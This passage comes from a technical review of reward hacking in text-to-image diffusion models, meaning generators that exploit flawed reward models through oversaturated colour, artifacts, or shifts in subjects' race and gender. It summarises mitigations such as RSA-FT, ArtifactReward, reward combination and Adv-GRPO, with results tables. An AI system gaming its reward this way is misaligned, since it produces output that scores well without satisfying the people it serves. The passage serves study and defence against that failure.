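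The extra generation and backward pass should roughly double the computation for each update.

A short calculation shows what the image step does. Write $g=\nabla r(x)$ for the gradient and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives. For small $\rho$, the gradient at the lowered image is

$$\nabla r\!\left(x-\rho\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right)\approx g-\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}=\nabla\big(r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla r(x)\|\big).$$

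The generator therefore trains on the reward minus a penalty for steepness, without computing $H$. The weight step similarly penalises weights whose high reward would drop if they changed slightly. It comes from sharpness-aware minimization, an existing method for training networks that generalise better. Kim and Sim report that each step helped on its own and that the two together helped most.

If the reward is linear, $H$ is zero and the image step changes nothing. The best radius was also too small to change the image visibly, so the image step should help with pixel-level errors but do little about a reward that gives higher scores to the wrong colours.

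Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to several methods that train on a reward's gradient. The target was HPSv2.1, an updated HPSv2. These are the scores on HPSv2's own test prompts, before and after adding RSA-FT:

| Generator | Training method | HPSv2.1 ×100 (target) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
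| | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.903 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 1.452 |
| SDXL | None | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| | ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
| | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
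| | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

The ImageReward score of 1.452 for DRTune is doubtful, because the paper's text gives 0.903 for the same result.

RSA-FT raised both held-out scores in every row, though some gains were tiny. In three rows, PickScore was below the untuned generator's after ordinary training but above it with RSA-FT.

RSA-FT also raised the target reward every time, so the held-out gains could come from better optimisation as well as from less hacking. For example, AlignProp without RSA-FT raised its target reward, HPSv2.1, by only 1.36 points, whereas a hacked generator would normally show a large rise. RSA-FT seems to have helped AlignProp learn at all.

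The rise in PickScore per point of HPSv2.1, measured from the untuned generator, roughly separates the two effects. RSA-FT increased this ratio from 0.04 to 0.14 for ReFL on SDXL, which suggests that more of the gain was real. The ratio stayed near 0.12 for ReFL and DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5. RSA-FT therefore appears to reduce hacking in some settings and only to optimise better in others. Comparing runs stopped at the same HPSv2.1 score would test this properly.

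Seventeen people also compared images that SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 generated with and without RSA-FT. They preferred the RSA-FT images in 57–65% of comparisons for appearance and 57–68% for agreement with the prompt. Kim and Sim call this supporting evidence and say the study lacks the statistical power for firm conclusions.

### Teaching a reward to notice artifacts

Smoothing can't add a penalty for a flaw that the reward ignores. The full results of Hong and colleagues' test on 202 pairs of clean and flawed images show how common this problem is. Accuracy counts each tie as half:

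| Reward | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |

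MANIQA and DeQA were both built to rate image quality, but neither did better than HPS. The aesthetic score and MANIQA ranked the flawed image first more often than chance would easily explain, so optimising for them may encourage artifacts.

Grounding DINO fails differently from ORM, mostly by giving both images in a pair the same score. It did this in 143 of 202 pairs, and it favoured the clean image in 46 of the other 59. If every image in a Flow-GRPO group gets the same reward, training does not favour the clean ones. A generator trained with an object detector as its reward can therefore start producing bent rackets and duplicated limbs without losing any reward.

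The last row is Hong and colleagues' own repair. ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal model, and leaves its weights unchanged. The model receives an image and an instruction to answer "yes" if it contains unrealistic artifacts and "no" if it doesn't. The reward is the probability of "no", relative to the two answers together:

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

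The researchers labelled about 200 generated images as clean or flawed and used them to improve the instruction. In each round, an optimiser finds images that the current instruction misclassifies, has a language model suggest what went wrong, and writes new versions of the instruction. It keeps the versions that give the correct labels the highest probability. The initial instruction was a short question about unrealistic artifacts. One optimised version focuses on lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

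An accuracy of 0.80 is a large improvement, but it still leaves 39 of the 202 test pairs in the wrong order. Hong and colleagues don't say whether these pairs were separate from the images used to improve the instruction. If they overlapped, the true accuracy may be lower.

The training results provide a better test. Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to each of their earlier reward settings and had GPT-4o rate the images on WISE. These are the results for Janus-Pro-7B, without and with ArtifactReward:

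| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4340 |
| HPS | 0.4745 → 0.6605 | 0.6530 → 0.5815 | 0.4160 → 0.4255 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.5170 → 0.6295 | 0.5435 → 0.5465 | 0.4445 → 0.4470 |
| ORM | 0.5800 → 0.6355 | 0.5975 → 0.5840 | 0.4420 → 0.4665 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.5697 → 0.6470 | 0.6755 → 0.5880 | 0.4780 → 0.4775 |

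Realism rose in every setting, and it rose most with HPS, where training had previously lowered it. Aesthetic ratings fell where HPS was among the rewards, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour. With HPS, the smaller Janus-Pro-1B also rose in realism, from 0.4515 to 0.5760, and fell in aesthetics, from 0.6115 to 0.5470.

The check is fairly independent because GPT-4o is a different model from the one behind ArtifactReward. But both are multimodal language models and may miss the same flaws, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

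ArtifactReward works only alongside another reward. A plain grey picture contains no artifacts, so the score alone could favour empty images. The score is also computed without the source photograph, so an edit that replaced the sitter in a portrait with a well-drawn stranger could still get the highest score.

### When several rewards help

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS is a case of combining rewards whose errors differ. Suppose that two rewards each equal the true quality plus an error with standard deviation $s$, and that the correlation between their errors is $c$. The error of their average has standard deviation

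$$s\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

Averaging two rewards reduces the error by about 29% when their errors are unrelated ($c=0$), but by only 5% when $c=0.8$. Two rewards built on similar networks and data may therefore offer little more protection than one. These percentages don't predict how much hacking will remain, because an optimiser searches for images with unusually large errors.

Combining two rewards works best when each penalises the other's exploits. When Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval alone, it drew the right objects but often left out the background. When they added HPSv2.1, the generator still drew the right objects but produced richer scenes, because a preference reward gives low scores to bare backgrounds.

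They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, HPSv2.1 and CLIP similarity together. Its GenEval score reached 0.924, compared with 0.976 when GenEval was the only target, and its HPSv2.1 score reached 0.313, compared with 0.364. Some of the improvement in the images may come from optimising each reward less strongly than when it is the only target. The three scores can't be used to test this because all of them were targets.

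According to Liang and colleagues, the combination reduced and delayed hacking but didn't end it. Shortcuts could still take over with long enough training, so the researchers recommend stopping early. Their evidence for the improvement consists of example images. Their result fits Hong and colleagues' finding that HPS and Grounding DINO together gave steadier gains but still produced artifacts.

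The pair test shows why that combination fell short. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. The ranking of those pairs therefore depends on HPS alone, which is barely better than chance at spotting artifacts. If neither reward detects a flaw, no weighting of the two will penalise it.

Training on a combination of rewards can also favour whichever reward is easier to raise. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, used Flow-GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore and a reward that uses optical character recognition (OCR) to check the words in an image. OCR accuracy reached 0.91, as high as in training on the OCR reward alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the untuned generator's 21.70.

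### Retraining the reward against the generator

The longer a generator trains against a fixed reward, the more opportunity it has to exploit the reward's flaws. Mao and colleagues therefore developed Adv-GRPO, which updates the reward as the generator learns. The method relies on reference images, which they made by running a stronger generator, Qwen-Image, eight times for each prompt.

When PickScore is the reward, training alternates between two operations. The generator normally learns by Flow-GRPO's method, from groups of 16 images per prompt. Meanwhile, the trainer compares the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images. If the generated images score higher, it treats this as a sign of hacking and retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to minimise

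$$-\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{ref}}[\log R(x)]-\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{gen}}[\log(1-R(x))].$$

This loss falls as the reference images' scores rise and the generated images' scores fall. Suppose the generator has learned to earn high scores with lurid colours that the reference images lack. Retraining the reward model makes lurid colour count against an image, so the exploit no longer raises the score. Preference rewards normally have no level above which a higher score becomes suspicious, but the reference images provide one.

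After training, Adv-GRPO had a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82. This makes the human evaluation especially informative, because it compares image quality at nearly equal target reward. Twelve expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts in each reward setting, and Adv-GRPO won 70.0% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO for image quality. The paper's introduction gives the same figure for aesthetics. A generator can therefore reach about the same score with much less visible damage. Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84.

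Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains. Against untuned Stable Diffusion 3, Adv-GRPO won 72.6% of comparisons on aesthetics but did worse on image quality, so training on PickScore still sacrificed some quality for aesthetic appeal.

The OCR reward follows a fixed rule, so they couldn't retrain it in this way. Instead, they combined it with CLIP similarity to a reference image. With both methods at 0.91 OCR accuracy, evaluators preferred the aesthetics of their images to Flow-GRPO's in 85.3% of comparisons. Their images still looked somewhat less attractive than the untuned generator's.

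Their other version drops preference rewards. It trains a small classifier on features from a frozen DINOv2 to distinguish reference images from generated ones, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. The classifier scores the whole image and a random selection of patches, so the reward depends on local texture as well as composition. The classifier receives ten updates for every generator update.

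Evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO with this reward to the untuned generator in 72.4% of comparisons for aesthetics, and it also won on quality and agreement with the prompt. Scores that training hadn't targeted rose too, with GenEval going from 0.61 to 0.69, OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and PickScore from 21.70 to 21.90. Gains in untargeted scores are better evidence of a general improvement than a large rise in a target reward.

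The classifier doesn't measure quality directly, though. If it could learn any function, its best output under the logarithmic loss above would be

$$R(x)=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities of the image among the reference and generated images. The DINOv2 version uses a different loss but also rewards whatever makes an image look like the references. Mao and colleagues demonstrate this when they switch to anime or science-fiction references and the generator adopts those styles. If Qwen-Image and the generator make the same mistake equally often, the classifier has no reason to penalise it.

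### Preferences about the people in an image

Reward models also differ in how they score pictures of different people. *Bias at the End of the Score* examined how these differences affect optimised images, using ReNO to adjust the starting noise of three fast generators. Some prompts named a job or an activity, such as a doctor working in a hospital, without specifying race or gender. Optimisation on ImageReward and HPS shifted subjects from Black to White, and apparent gender also changed. An automatic classifier relabelled women as men in more than 39% of cases after optimisation on ImageReward and more than 26% after optimisation on CLIP.

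When prompts specified the subject's race and gender, optimising for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual. The average increase was 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A separate measure of exposed skin rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

Other rewards besides HPS and ImageReward also had a racial preference before any optimisation. On the same sets of matched images, CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last. VQAScore, which is based on a multimodal model's answer to whether an image matches a text, ranked White subjects above Black ones for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones. For prompts that named an occupation, the rewards' scores also correlated with the share of women in that occupation in US labour statistics. Optimisation can therefore raise the reward by changing a person's apparent race or gender,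 even when the prompt gives no reason to do so.

Smoothing can't be relied on to remove such a preference. Let $a$ and $b$ be equally good pictures of two people, and let $S(x)=r(x)-\tilde r(x)$ be the amount that RSA-FT's worst-case step takes off an image's score. Then

$$\tilde r(a)-\tilde r(b)=\big[r(a)-r(b)\big]-\big[S(a)-S(b)\big].$$

If the reward is equally steep around both pictures, the last bracket is zero and the smoothing leaves the preference unchanged. The smoothing compares each picture only with its near neighbours, but changing one person into another is a large change to the picture.

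An artifact detector doesn't help either, because neither picture contains an artifact. Averaging HPS with ImageReward would keep the preference they share, and using one as a held-out check on the other could make the shift look like an improvement. Adv-GRPO could counteract the bias if its reference images showed a suitable mix of people, but references with the same imbalance would reinforce it. A more direct fix would be to train the reward model on matched pictures that differ only in the subject's race or gender, and penalize it for scoring them differently.
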